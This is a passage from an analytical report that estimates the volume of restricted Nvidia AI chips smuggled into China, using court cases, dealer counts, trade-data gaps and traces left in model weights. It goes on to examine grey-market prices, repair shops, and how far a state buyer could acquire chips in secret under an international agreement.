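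If the allegation is true and replaces the whole Megaspeed entry, the alleged cases would come to at most 411,000 H100e, an increase of almost half. This could mean that the total is far above 660,000, or that the total is still 660,000 and journalists and investigators have now found about 60% of it. Neither reading is obviously wrong, because new cases are evidence about both how much smuggling there was and how good people are at finding it. A method that divides the known cases by a detection rate therefore needs a separate way to estimate that rate.

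A single discovery rate also ignores differences between large and small smugglers. Suppose investigators discovered half of the chips moved by schemes the size of Super Micro and Megaspeed, but only 5% of those moved by small sellers. Without any discounts, the two big cases would imply about 500,000 H100e and the ten small ones about 600,000. The total of 1.1 million is almost the same as with a uniform rate of 25%, but more than half the chips would have travelled in small lots, most of them undiscovered.

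The amount of smuggling a study finds also depends on which records it searches. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched government records, trade data and corporate data. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found Chinese procurement records, covering July 2025 to January 2026, of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, and they must, because the shipments it found are worth less than 3% of what Company-1 allegedly sent to China in about three weeks.

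### From dealers to a total

In the resale method, Epoch AI estimates how many vendors sell smuggled chips in China, multiplies that by how many chips each sells in a year, and corrects for chips that never pass through a vendor. This method doesn't need a detection rate.

For 2024 it uses a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors from CNAS's model. This fits two newspaper investigations from that year. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. For annual sales per vendor, it uses CNAS's 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips. Many of the Journal's sellers handled dozens of chips a month. Vendors told the Times of orders for 200 or 300 chips, and one described an order for 2,000.

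Epoch AI gives the number of vendors a lognormal distribution, in which half the typical value is as likely as double. The median of such a distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's ends. If sales per vendor follow the same shape, the 2024 calculation is:

- Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75
- Chips per vendor: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565
- Chips sold by vendors: 75 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000
- Adding chips that bypass vendors: 118,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 144,000

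The last step uses Epoch AI's estimate that about 82% of smuggled chips (90% interval: 57% to 96%) go through middlemen whom journalists could in principle find. The rest go straight to companies that arrange their own imports.

The result of 144,000 is close to the CNAS median, as expected given where the inputs came from. It is a little too low because it uses the median vendor's sales instead of the average. The range is so wide that a few very large sellers raise the average to about 2,700 chips per vendor a year. If vendors' sales varied independently, 75 vendors would sell around 200,000 chips in total. Epoch AI takes a middle course, in which vendors vary individually but good and bad years affect all of them together. Its published figure for 2024, which combines the resale and diversion methods, is 169,000 chips.

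The 2025 calculation is weaker because journalists reported less on the number of vendors, so Epoch AI widened its interval for that number to between 20 and 200, with a median of about 63. It also raised the upper limit on sales per vendor for April to July, when US rules cut off the H20, because the Financial Times had found one dealer, Gate of the Era, selling almost $400 million worth of chips. The newspaper reported more than $1 billion of sales in total over those months, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

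The estimates could be too high or too low. Most of the sellers interviewed in the press reports that CNAS used said they worked with several distributors. If one dealer buys from another, both will report the sale, and multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor counts the chip twice. Dealers also have a reason to exaggerate the size of their business. Smuggling could also be undercounted. Epoch AI bases the 82% figure partly on the fact that every known diversion case went through middlemen, but a company that bought through its own front firm and never advertised would be unlikely to appear among the known cases. A government running a secret program would presumably buy in the same way.

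### Do the estimates confirm each other?

Epoch AI combines its two methods by drawing a total from each and averaging the draws, with more weight on diversion. This raises the lower end of the interval to 290,000 H100e, compared with 180,000 for the diversion method alone and 230,000 for the resale method alone. The average is rarely very low because an unusually low draw from one method is usually paired with an ordinary draw from the other. Averaging also raises the median, as Epoch AI notes, because both distributions have long upper tails.

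This is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors. If we instead assume that only one method is right, with an equal chance of it being either, and that both distributions are roughly lognormal, the 90% interval runs from about 200,000 to 1.9 million. Epoch AI thinks it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but "very likely" would be a fair description, because its diversion method implies about a one-in-five chance that the total is lower.

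Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the list of resale evidence, but they account for only about 9,000 H100e. A larger overlap may involve the billion dollars of sales that the Financial Times reported for April to July 2025. Company-1's alleged $510 million of shipments fell within those months, and the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro as a brand popular on the grey market. Epoch AI can't tell how many of these were the same machines. Counting a chip under both methods does not inflate the total, because the two estimates are averaged rather than added, but the shared evidence makes them more likely to agree than independent estimates would be.

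The agreement between the three groups is even weaker evidence, because their estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure for 2024 unchanged. Epoch AI says that the CNAS model "strongly inspired" its resale method, and it thanks Grunewald and Fist, who built that model, and Zakaria for their comments. All three groups rely on the same few press investigations. The new evidence in the later work concerns Super Micro and Megaspeed, and both later estimates use it in some form.

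ChinaTalk reports one check, in which two of its analysts made separate estimates and compared notes only afterwards. Zakaria added up China's legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented computing power abroad and got 2.8 million H100e. His colleague Nick Corvino started from what it would take to train and run China's AI models and got nearly the same number. But smuggled chips are only 16% of Zakaria's total, and his interval runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the smuggling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two without the check showing it.

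### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics provide evidence that doesn't depend on dealers or prosecutors. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so a large difference between their records may mean that someone hid goods on one side. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

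The difference is consistent with smuggling. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so a Chinese importer has little reason to disguise them at home, but an exporter in Malaysia does, because an honest declaration would help American investigators. In one apparent example from October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 30 AI servers that the exporter had allegedly declared as electronic components, Outlook India reports. Officials linked the servers to a suspected syndicate behind five attempted shipments, including 72 servers seized in June.

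If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of chips as Company-1, at the same prices, it bought about 180,000 H100e. Smuggled chips sell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and if Chinese customs recorded the higher price, the total is closer to 90,000 to 120,000. Across both cases, the chips that passed through this one transit country equal roughly a seventh to a quarter of Epoch AI's median of 660,000. They shouldn't be added to that median, since many of them probably belong to schemes that Epoch AI already counts or allows for.

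Innocent explanations could account for part of the gap. Countries often report different trade figures because they value goods differently, or because the importer records where a machine was made while the exporter records where it was sent. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore might count as Malaysian in only one country's figures. Customs categories are also broad. Tom's Hardware reported in April 2025 that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia had risen to $1.87 billion in March, from $402 million a year earlier. But that category covers more than AI servers, and Malaysia was building many data centers of its own. Juniewicz says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling, and a firmer conclusion would require shipment-level records.

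Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records worldwide, that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI's earlier count, which excluded smuggled chips, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Adding its median estimate for smuggled chips, about 3%, gives a little more than 8%. The two counts cover different periods and measure different things, so this is only a loose check, but it does not suggest that the smuggling estimate is too high.

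### Traces in the weights of Chinese models

A very different kind of evidence comes from the weights that Chinese developers publish with their models, which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has examined. His *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs on 12 November 2026, reports that six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group carry traces of Blackwell chips.

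The method uses the random-looking numbers that a developer fills a model with before training. A standard program generates them from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its cores, so the number of cores determines which number lands in which position. A B200 or B300 has 148 cores, and a GB200 or GB300 (the versions that Nvidia pairs with its own central processor) has 152. Training changes most of the numbers, but a few stay the same, for example those for words that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged numbers.

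Chance can't explain the matches. In a search of that size, the best accidental match would reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands above random variation), while the best evidence for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 sigma. A Russian news report, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), describes tests on real hardware in which a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 failed. DePue also tried his method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time.

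Outsiders have only partly checked DePue's results. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, cites his statement that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified them, but he doesn't name the researchers. DePue has published his code, but in mid-November the public files still lacked data for two of the six models, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. Specially configured AMD accelerators could leave a similar pattern. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others, and those AMD chips are restricted too.

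Estimating the number of smuggled chips from these traces is much harder. DePue estimates that the five training runs needed between 500 and 3,000 Blackwell chips each, assuming that the developers trained each model on the hardware that created its starting values. The total is about 7,000 to 9,000 chips, or roughly 20,000 H100e, which is only 3% of Epoch AI's median. The method also can't distinguish an H100 from the once-legal H800, so it gives no information about the H100s that probably made up most of the smuggled chips in 2024.

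The traces also don't show where the chips were. As Unemployment Labs acknowledges, the findings don't establish how the developers got access or whether anyone broke export rules. The developers could have rented Blackwells in another country, which was generally legal at the time. Industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could rent about a million H100e abroad, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. They could probably use this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay over long distances. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, and they can do so in a data center in Malaysia as well as in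 one in China.

There is some evidence against the rental explanation for DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a claim from unnamed sources that smugglers installed Blackwells in data centers abroad, waited for the server companies to inspect them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Some months later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek's Blackwells were believed to be in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of American chips before releasing the model. If DePue is right, some traces remained. The official didn't say how DeepSeek had obtained the hardware, and the two accounts may come from the same intelligence, so they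 shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

At least some Blackwells have physically reached China. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 chips in a Shanghai data center to a sample it had legally delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The rack is a GB300 system, so its chips would leave the same 152-core trace that DePue found in Moonshot's Kimi K3. He estimates that training that model would have taken 28 to 42 such racks.

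## What did smuggled chips cost, and could buyers keep them running?

In 2024 and 2025, a Chinese buyer could usually get a smuggled AI server for at most about twice the foreign price. By late 2026, dealers in China were asking several times the foreign price for the newest servers, and some dealers had none left. The increase gives some idea of how the trade reacts when governments close smuggling routes. It also makes Nvidia's claim that smuggled chips are hardly worth having without Nvidia's support hard to believe.

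### What a server cost

Markups are hard to measure because Nvidia doesn't disclose server prices and large customers negotiate discounts. IFP found in March 2026 that American online sellers were asking $30,000 to $34,000 for an H200, while Chinese companies had reportedly placed legal orders at $27,000. "List price" below therefore means either what ordinary customers pay outside China or what Epoch AI estimates the manufacturer charged.

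Epoch AI puts the resale price at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Two of its cases include both prices. One dealer reportedly sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million, or 2.1 times their value, and another sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million for $230 million, or 1.3 times their value.

The clearest example for the H100 is the broker William's $120 million order. Quartz, relaying The Information, reports that the servers contained 2,400 H100s, so the buyer paid $50,000 per chip. That is twice the $25,000 at which Epoch AI values the H100s in two other cases. But the 27 servers that Lui allegedly ordered from an American manufacturer cost about $35,000 per chip, perhaps because that price covers the whole machine. William's buyer paid about 1.4 times that price.

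The markup on the B200 was similar. Traders told Reuters in July 2025 that a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan (about $418,000), according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Epoch AI's conversions between dollars and chips imply that the manufacturer charged roughly $37,000 per B200, or $300,000 for eight, so buyers paid at least 1.4 times the manufacturer's price.

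Prices are best documented for the B300, although mostly in second-hand accounts. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports a Reuters comparison of prices in late 2025 and April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* relays a Financial Times article from June. The Insider's *WP* and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) summarise what dealers in Shenzhen told Washington Post reporters in November. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), the weakest of these sources, relays the South China Morning Post.

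| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Price in the United States | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | about $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | about $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | about $550,000 (April price) | 2 or more |
| September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000 to $600,000 (November estimate) | 3.3 to 4 |
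| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 6.8 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 |

The last two rows differ mainly because the sources disagree about the American price. The Chinese price barely changed between them.

Dealers were asking $3 million, but fewer people may have paid it than the listings suggest. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports that the New York Post could not verify the online listings, and that people in the trade warned that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers. A Shenzhen dealer told the Washington Post that demand becomes very low above a certain price, which is bad for his business.

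Even so, the increase is too large and too widely reported to dismiss. Older hardware also became more expensive. The price of a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 in June.

Reuters' sources blamed the spring increase partly on the Super Micro prosecution in March, which had frightened suppliers. Demand was also growing quickly because Chinese AI companies needed more chips to serve their customers. The autumn increase came as Washington prepared and then issued its November rule. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that Nvidia then asked its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Since supply fell while demand rose, the price can't show how much each contributed.

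### What happened when the H20 disappeared

The US government cut off H20 sales to China in April 2025, which allows a rough test of how quickly smugglers can respond to demand. In May, several Chinese distributors began selling B200s to companies that supply data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. The newspaper examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the restriction, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*.

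Epoch AI converts these sales to 44,000 H100e, slightly more than its estimate for an average quarter of 2024 (40,000), and the newspaper can't have seen every contract. The figure is also close to the computing power China lost in H20 imports. Chinese companies had imported 220,000 H100e of H20s since the chip's introduction in 2024, or 44,000 per quarter if the imports were spread over five quarters.

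The timing makes it doubtful that smugglers replaced the H20 within three months. Nvidia began shipping B200s in larger quantities around the same time, so buyers would have wanted them even if the H20 had stayed legal. Company-1 had probably ordered many of the servers in its alleged $510 million of shipments before the restriction, because they left for China only weeks after it. So some of the billion dollars' worth of chips would probably have reached China even without the restriction.

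Prices suggest that supply was still plentiful in 2025. A markup of 1.4 on a banned server is modest, and the B300's markup was close to zero at the end of the year. Renting an Nvidia chip was also cheaper in China than in the United States until 2026, which the Financial Times attributed to abundant smuggled hardware.

In 2026, by contrast, the price of a B300 server rose more than fivefold in a year, yet one Shenzhen reseller said in December that the servers had "long been out of stock" for both purchase and rent. Two resellers said delivery was taking several weeks or longer. Outside China, thousands of B300s were for sale. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays CNBC's report that the owners had intended them for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, a practice the November rule now restricts. Dealers were running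 out even though a smuggler who could buy a server for $600,000 and sell it in Shenzhen for $3 million would make $2.4 million before expenses.

Supply therefore seems to depend more on whether the routes are open than on the price. However, this evidence is only a few weeks old. New routes take time to set up, since Company-1 needed false leases and a warehouse, but a profit of $2.4 million per server is a strong reason to try. One trader told the New York Post that existing supply could run out within two or three months, after which getting more into China would be very hard, though traders benefit when customers believe this.

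### Did legal sales reduce demand?

Epoch AI notes that demand on the grey market seemed to fall at first after Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Beijing imposed its own restrictions a few weeks later, and it is unclear whether buyers went back to smuggled chips.

Legal H20s were unlikely to replace all smuggled chips. A smuggled B200 server priced at 3 million yuan cost around $21,000 per H100e, counting each chip as about 2.5 H100e, while China's legal H20 imports had cost about $80,000 per H100e. Even with the dealer's markup, the smuggled server cost roughly a quarter as much for the same computing power. A company that only wanted to run models could still prefer the H20 for its fast memory, but Reuters' sources expected companies training large models to want H100s. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Chris Miller,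 who wrote a history of the chip industry, makes a similar point about Blackwell chips, which were still banned and far better than anything China could make.

Legal sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, would have been a better test, but Beijing kept it out for months after Washington allowed its sale. Liu, in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*, reported that the Chinese government planned to let some of the largest AI companies buy a small number to ease a shortage. Reuters' sources said that uncertainty over the H200 was one reason for the B300's higher price in April. Permission to buy chips evidently does little to reduce smuggling if the chips don't arrive.

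### Running hardware without the manufacturer

Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that using restricted products without its support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". In 2026 it called data centers built from smuggled chips a "dead-end". The company has an interest in discouraging smuggling, or at least in appearing to. Buyers who paid $1 million for a server in April evidently disagreed with it, although the lack of support is still a handicap.

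Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a faulty chip under a warranty that normally lasts three years. It can't legally do this for restricted chips in China, so owners there go to independent repair shops. BNN Bloomberg's report describes about a dozen such firms in July 2025. One had repaired gaming chips for 15 years before it began working on AI chips in late 2024, and was soon repairing up to 500 a month. Its test room could hold 256 servers, so it could check repaired chips under conditions like those in a customer's data center. A second firm could repair up to 200 a month. Repairs include replacing fans and fixing circuit boards and memory. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes how shops also salvage usable parts from dead boards.

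The first firm charged between $1,400 and $2,800 per chip, and the second about 10% of the original price. Industry sources said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. If that's right, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a year, costing about $3 million to $14 million. The larger of the two firms could have handled that volume, 170 to 420 repairs a month, alone.

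At the same failure rate, the country's smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 466,000, would eventually need 93,000 to 233,000 repairs a year. If each of the dozen repair firms matched the average of the two in the Reuters report, together they could repair about 50,000 a year. Most of the chips were too new to need repair in 2025, and the repair trade has probably grown since, but a buyer in 2027 may have to wait a long time for repairs.

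Breakdowns also interrupt training. In a three-month run on 10,000 H100s, between 500 and 1,200 chips would fail at these rates, or one every two to four hours. Engineers running a large cluster use software that regularly saves the model's progress and restarts the run from the last saved copy after a failure. They also need working chips to replace the failed ones. A company with a warranty can get them from Nvidia, but a smuggler's customer has to buy spares in advance.

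### Assembling a cluster from mixed lots

A buyer who wants 10,000 identical chips may have to collect them in small lots. Erich Grunewald, who helped build the CNAS estimate, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data center. The smaller lots can be mixed. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (Zhao, Wee and colleagues) uses corporate filings to identify nearly 400 servers at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with ties to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The servers came from two manufacturers. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwells. At eight chips each, they held about 3,200 chips.

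Mixing chip types is a much bigger problem for training than for inference. The chips in a training run normally finish each step together, so a B300 that shares the work equally with H100s spends much of its time waiting. H100s and H200s are easier to combine because they have the same processing speed. In inference, each server can run its own copy of a model if the model fits in its memory.

A server comes with fast links between its own eight chips, but connecting 1,250 servers takes compatible network cards, switches and many kilometres of cable. A dealer selling servers one at a time may not supply any of this equipment. Chinese companies make their own switches, so missing parts would probably cause delays and lower performance rather than stop the project. There is little public evidence of how buyers of smuggled servers dealt with this. DePue's analysis suggests that Chinese developers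 trained models on as many as 3,000 Blackwells at once, but some or all of those clusters may have been in rented data centers abroad.

### The price of 10,000 H100s

10,000 H100s fill 1,250 servers. The table uses both of the list prices above, and excludes the building, electricity and most of the network.

| | At $25,000 per chip | At $35,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $250 million | $350 million |
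| Twice list price | $500 million | $700 million |
| Extra cost of smuggling | $250 million | $350 million |

The extra cost is 0.10% to 0.14% of China's announced 2025 defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion). For a smaller state with a military budget of $5 billion, it would be 5% to 7%. At five times list price, which is close to what dealers were asking for B300s in November, the extra cost would be $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion, or about half a percent of China's budget.

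A buyer with enough money could also solve most of the support problem. It could buy 1,200 spare chips at double the list price for $60 million to $84 million, enough to replace every chip that failed in a three-month run without repairs. It could also afford to lose some deposits to scammers. These costs would discourage a start-up but not a large government.

The number of chips on sale at one time is harder to change. A buyer placing typical orders of 200 or 300 chips would need 33 to 50 orders to collect 10,000, and would have to store the early ones while waiting for the rest. Four orders the size of William's would be quicker, but his was large enough that Nvidia sent inspectors. In late 2026, higher prices did not quickly increase the supply of B300s, so a buyer in a hurry might have had to settle for H200s, H100s or A100s.

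The skill to run smuggled chips varies by country. China has many engineers who have built large clusters from legally imported chips, and repair shops already familiar with the banned models. Another government might have the money for 10,000 chips but few people who could connect and maintain them. It would then have to train its own engineers or hire foreigners, who would know about the project.

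## What changes when the buyer is a state?

In October 2023, when the known smuggling cases involved a few AI chips at a time, Grunewald, Aird and Fist estimated how many chips China could obtain if it seriously tried. Their forecasts come closest to an estimate for a government buyer, because they covered everyone from smugglers whom the Chinese state merely tolerates to people it employs. The forecasts were almost certainly too low, since later estimates suggest that traders working for profit smuggled far more than the forecasters expected from an organised effort.

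A state has advantages that traders lack, but it would also have to keep its purchases secret, which traders inside China have hardly needed to do. Whether it would obtain more chips than they do depends mainly on how much secrecy would limit what it can buy.

### The 2023 forecasts

In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) estimated how many chips would reach China in 2025 if buyers aimed for large quantities and Washington took no new measures against them. Their median was 5,500, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. They saw about a 20% chance of more than 25,000 chips, enough, they thought, to sustain at least one Chinese AI lab. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which summarises and extends that work, puts the likely volume at thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

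The forecasters simulated two routes. In one, the buyer sets up shell companies in ten Asian countries, posing as AI start-ups, trading firms or biotech companies, and each shell orders about 100 chips a year from a local distributor. Grunewald and Aird counted 21 Nvidia distributors in those countries and assumed there would be 1.7 times as many by 2025. They also assumed that 60% of distributors would sell to a shell at any given time, that each willing distributor would serve three shells, and that 2% of the chips would get lost on the way.

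The other route uses real cloud companies as fronts. Each front rents space in a data center, serves a few customers and orders about 8,000 chips a year from Nvidia or a server builder. It keeps a fifth of them to look genuine and sends the rest to China. Grunewald and Aird assumed about two such fronts at a time. They thought more than about ten would attract attention, because the fronts would share odd habits, such as refusing help with installation or using the same software.

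| | Median for 2025 | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
| Cloud companies as fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |
| Overall judgement | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | about 20% |

CNAS's simulated results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, which it treats mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling is plausible.

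The cloud figure is easy to reproduce. Two fronts that each buy 8,000 chips and divert 80% of them would obtain about 12,500 after losing 2%. But multiplying the middle values for the shell route (21 × 0.6 × 1.7 × 3 × 100 × 0.98) gives about 6,300 chips, four times the published median, and the listed assumptions don't explain the gap. The forecasters may have underestimated the shell route, even by their own assumptions.

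### Why the forecasts were too low

Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers moved about 297,000 chips in 2025, more than 50 times the forecasters' median and well above the top of their interval. ChinaTalk's estimates imply about 238,000, also above the interval. Both totals are modelled, but a single prosecution also suggests that the forecasters' median was too low. If Company-1 bought roughly 80,000 chips over two years and sent at least half of them to China, as Epoch AI assumes, it alone moved an average of at least 20,000 a year.

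Much of the error comes from the size of the front companies. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs in less than three years, or about 50,000 a year, and Company-1 bought about 40,000 a year. Nobody has proved that Megaspeed diverted any chips, but its purchases show how much a young cloud company could buy. According to Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions*, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023, four days after a Singapore shell corporation bought it. Two fronts of this size that diverted 80% of their chips would send about 70,000 a year to China.

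Demand for smuggled chips also grew because Chinese companies could no longer legally buy the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Aird had guessed that smuggling would almost stop if there were enough of these chips. Both were still legal when they wrote, but BIS banned them later that month.

The remaining errors were matters of judgement. Grunewald and Aird set their overall estimate well below the cloud simulation, partly because they felt that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks. They also imagined a handful of organised operations, while Epoch AI's model has about 75 vendors operating in 2024. CNAS noted in 2023 that independent entrepreneurs seemed to be driving the trade, and expected larger and more formal networks later, partly because the Chinese state would come to care more about AI. The trade did reach a large scale, apparently without much direction from Beijing. A lack of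 state backing was therefore not what had limited it, and it would be a mistake to simply add something to the commercial total for a government's help.

### Why a state might get more

A government could save most of the dealer's markup by running its own network. Grunewald and Aird estimated what each chip would cost if the smugglers only had to cover their expenses, which they thought likely if the state ran the operation itself. The median extra cost was 25% through shell companies and 3.2% through cloud companies, with each front costing about $2.4 million a year to run. Both percentages are very uncertain, and the interval for the cloud route runs from 0.2% to 70%. At 3.2%, the extra cost of 10,000 H100s would be about $8 million to $11 million, compared with $250 million or more from a dealer charging double. Money matters less when sellers can't deliver at any price, as seems to have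 happened in Shenzhen in late 2026.

Buying slowly would help with that problem. Twenty-five shell companies buying 100 chips a year each would collect 10,000 chips in four years without any of them placing an order large enough to attract attention. But CNAS estimates that chip performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so by then the same money would buy about four times the computing power. A company racing its competitors can't wait that long. A state cheating on an agreement might be able to, because the agreement would be holding back its rivals in the meantime.

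An intelligence service could provide false identities, bank accounts and recruits inside the supply chain. The closest thing to evidence of this is the case of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. She became the company's controlling shareholder in March 2023, according to The Business Times' *Suspected Chinese spy Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025, firm says*.

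Even if she was an agent, the purchases may not have been an intelligence operation. Digital Journal's *Spies and silicon chips* (2026) reports that she was accused of gathering company secrets for Beijing, which is different from buying servers. Other reports accuse her of helping to divert chips. But Protos reports that Chinese companies such as Alibaba rented much of Megaspeed's computing power, which suggests an ordinary, if politically awkward, cloud business.

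The legal cover a state can give buyers at home is better documented. Under earlier export controls, American officials wanted to visit Chinese buyers to see how they were using sensitive goods. Grunewald and Aird cite research showing that the Chinese government limited the number of visits each year and often told the companies in advance. A 2004 deal meant to fix this required China to schedule visits within 60 days of a request, but only 35% of visits between 2005 and 2007 took place on time. These were checks on openly declared goods, and China would have much more reason to obstruct a visit to a secret data center.

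A state also controls its own border. Grunewald and Aird point out that customs checks are usually stricter for imports than for exports, so a smuggler working for the destination government avoids the stricter check. The government could also leave its purchases out of its customs data, which would close gaps like the $3.2 billion difference between the Chinese and Malaysian figures for servers.

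A state would still have to move the chips through other countries. One Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs 123 kilograms, so the 1,250 servers needed for 10,000 chips weigh about 154 tonnes, or more than two full loads for a large aircraft. Grunewald and Aird report a reviewer's suggestion that governments could use diplomatic bags, which customs officers are not allowed to open, but they doubt that this would work for large volumes or heavy servers.

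### Why a state might get less

The Chinese grey market is convenient because it is open. A government that promised to declare its chips would have to ban the sale of undeclared ones. Enforcing the ban would destroy the market where it could most easily have bought them. If it didn't enforce the ban, foreign journalists could find the shops as easily as they did in 2024, and other governments would ask why the shops were still there.

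Chip traders can also survive being caught far more easily than a secret program can. If ten separate schemes supplied chips and each had a one-in-four chance of discovery (Epoch AI's median detection rate, applied to schemes instead of chips), the trade would lose two or three schemes on average and carry on. A government that needed all ten to stay hidden would have only a 6% chance of that happening.

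This calculation overstates the government's risk of exposure if investigators who find a scheme can't tell who the final buyer was. If only one discovery in five led back to the government, the chance that none of the ten schemes did would be about 60%. Tracing appears to be difficult, since the public records of most American cases identify the middlemen but contain little about who ended up with the servers. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than prosecutors publish, as the official who said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia seemed to.

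An agreement would also make secret chip purchases a priority for every intelligence service whose government had signed it. In 2023, when BIS had about 240 people working on export enforcement and no program aimed at AI chips, Grunewald and Aird gave a 70% chance that it would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year if more than 25,000 chips a year were getting through. However, suspecting smuggling is much easier than finding the chips. Newspapers had described the trade in detail by 2024, but the Super Micro indictment came only in March 2026.

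The purchase would also become a different kind of offence. Under export controls, the person who breaks US law is usually a seller or a middleman, and the customer in China can say that the rules are America's concern. Under an agreement, the purchase would break a promise made by the buyer's own government, whether the buyer was a private customer or the government itself. Other signatories could respond by cutting off legal chips or by abandoning the limits themselves. A state with large legal imports would have the most to lose. If Malaysia or Singapore had also signed, they would be obliged to stop the transit trade and could no longer treat doing so as a favour to Washington.

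Finally, a network needs people, and a reviewer told Grunewald and Aird that competent executives willing to run a front company might be hard to find. Grunewald and Aird thought this was unlikely to be a serious obstacle, and the cases since then mostly support them. But keeping such people quiet is harder than recruiting them. Ting-Wei Sun, the broker in the Super Micro case, has agreed to testify against the others if prosecutors ask.

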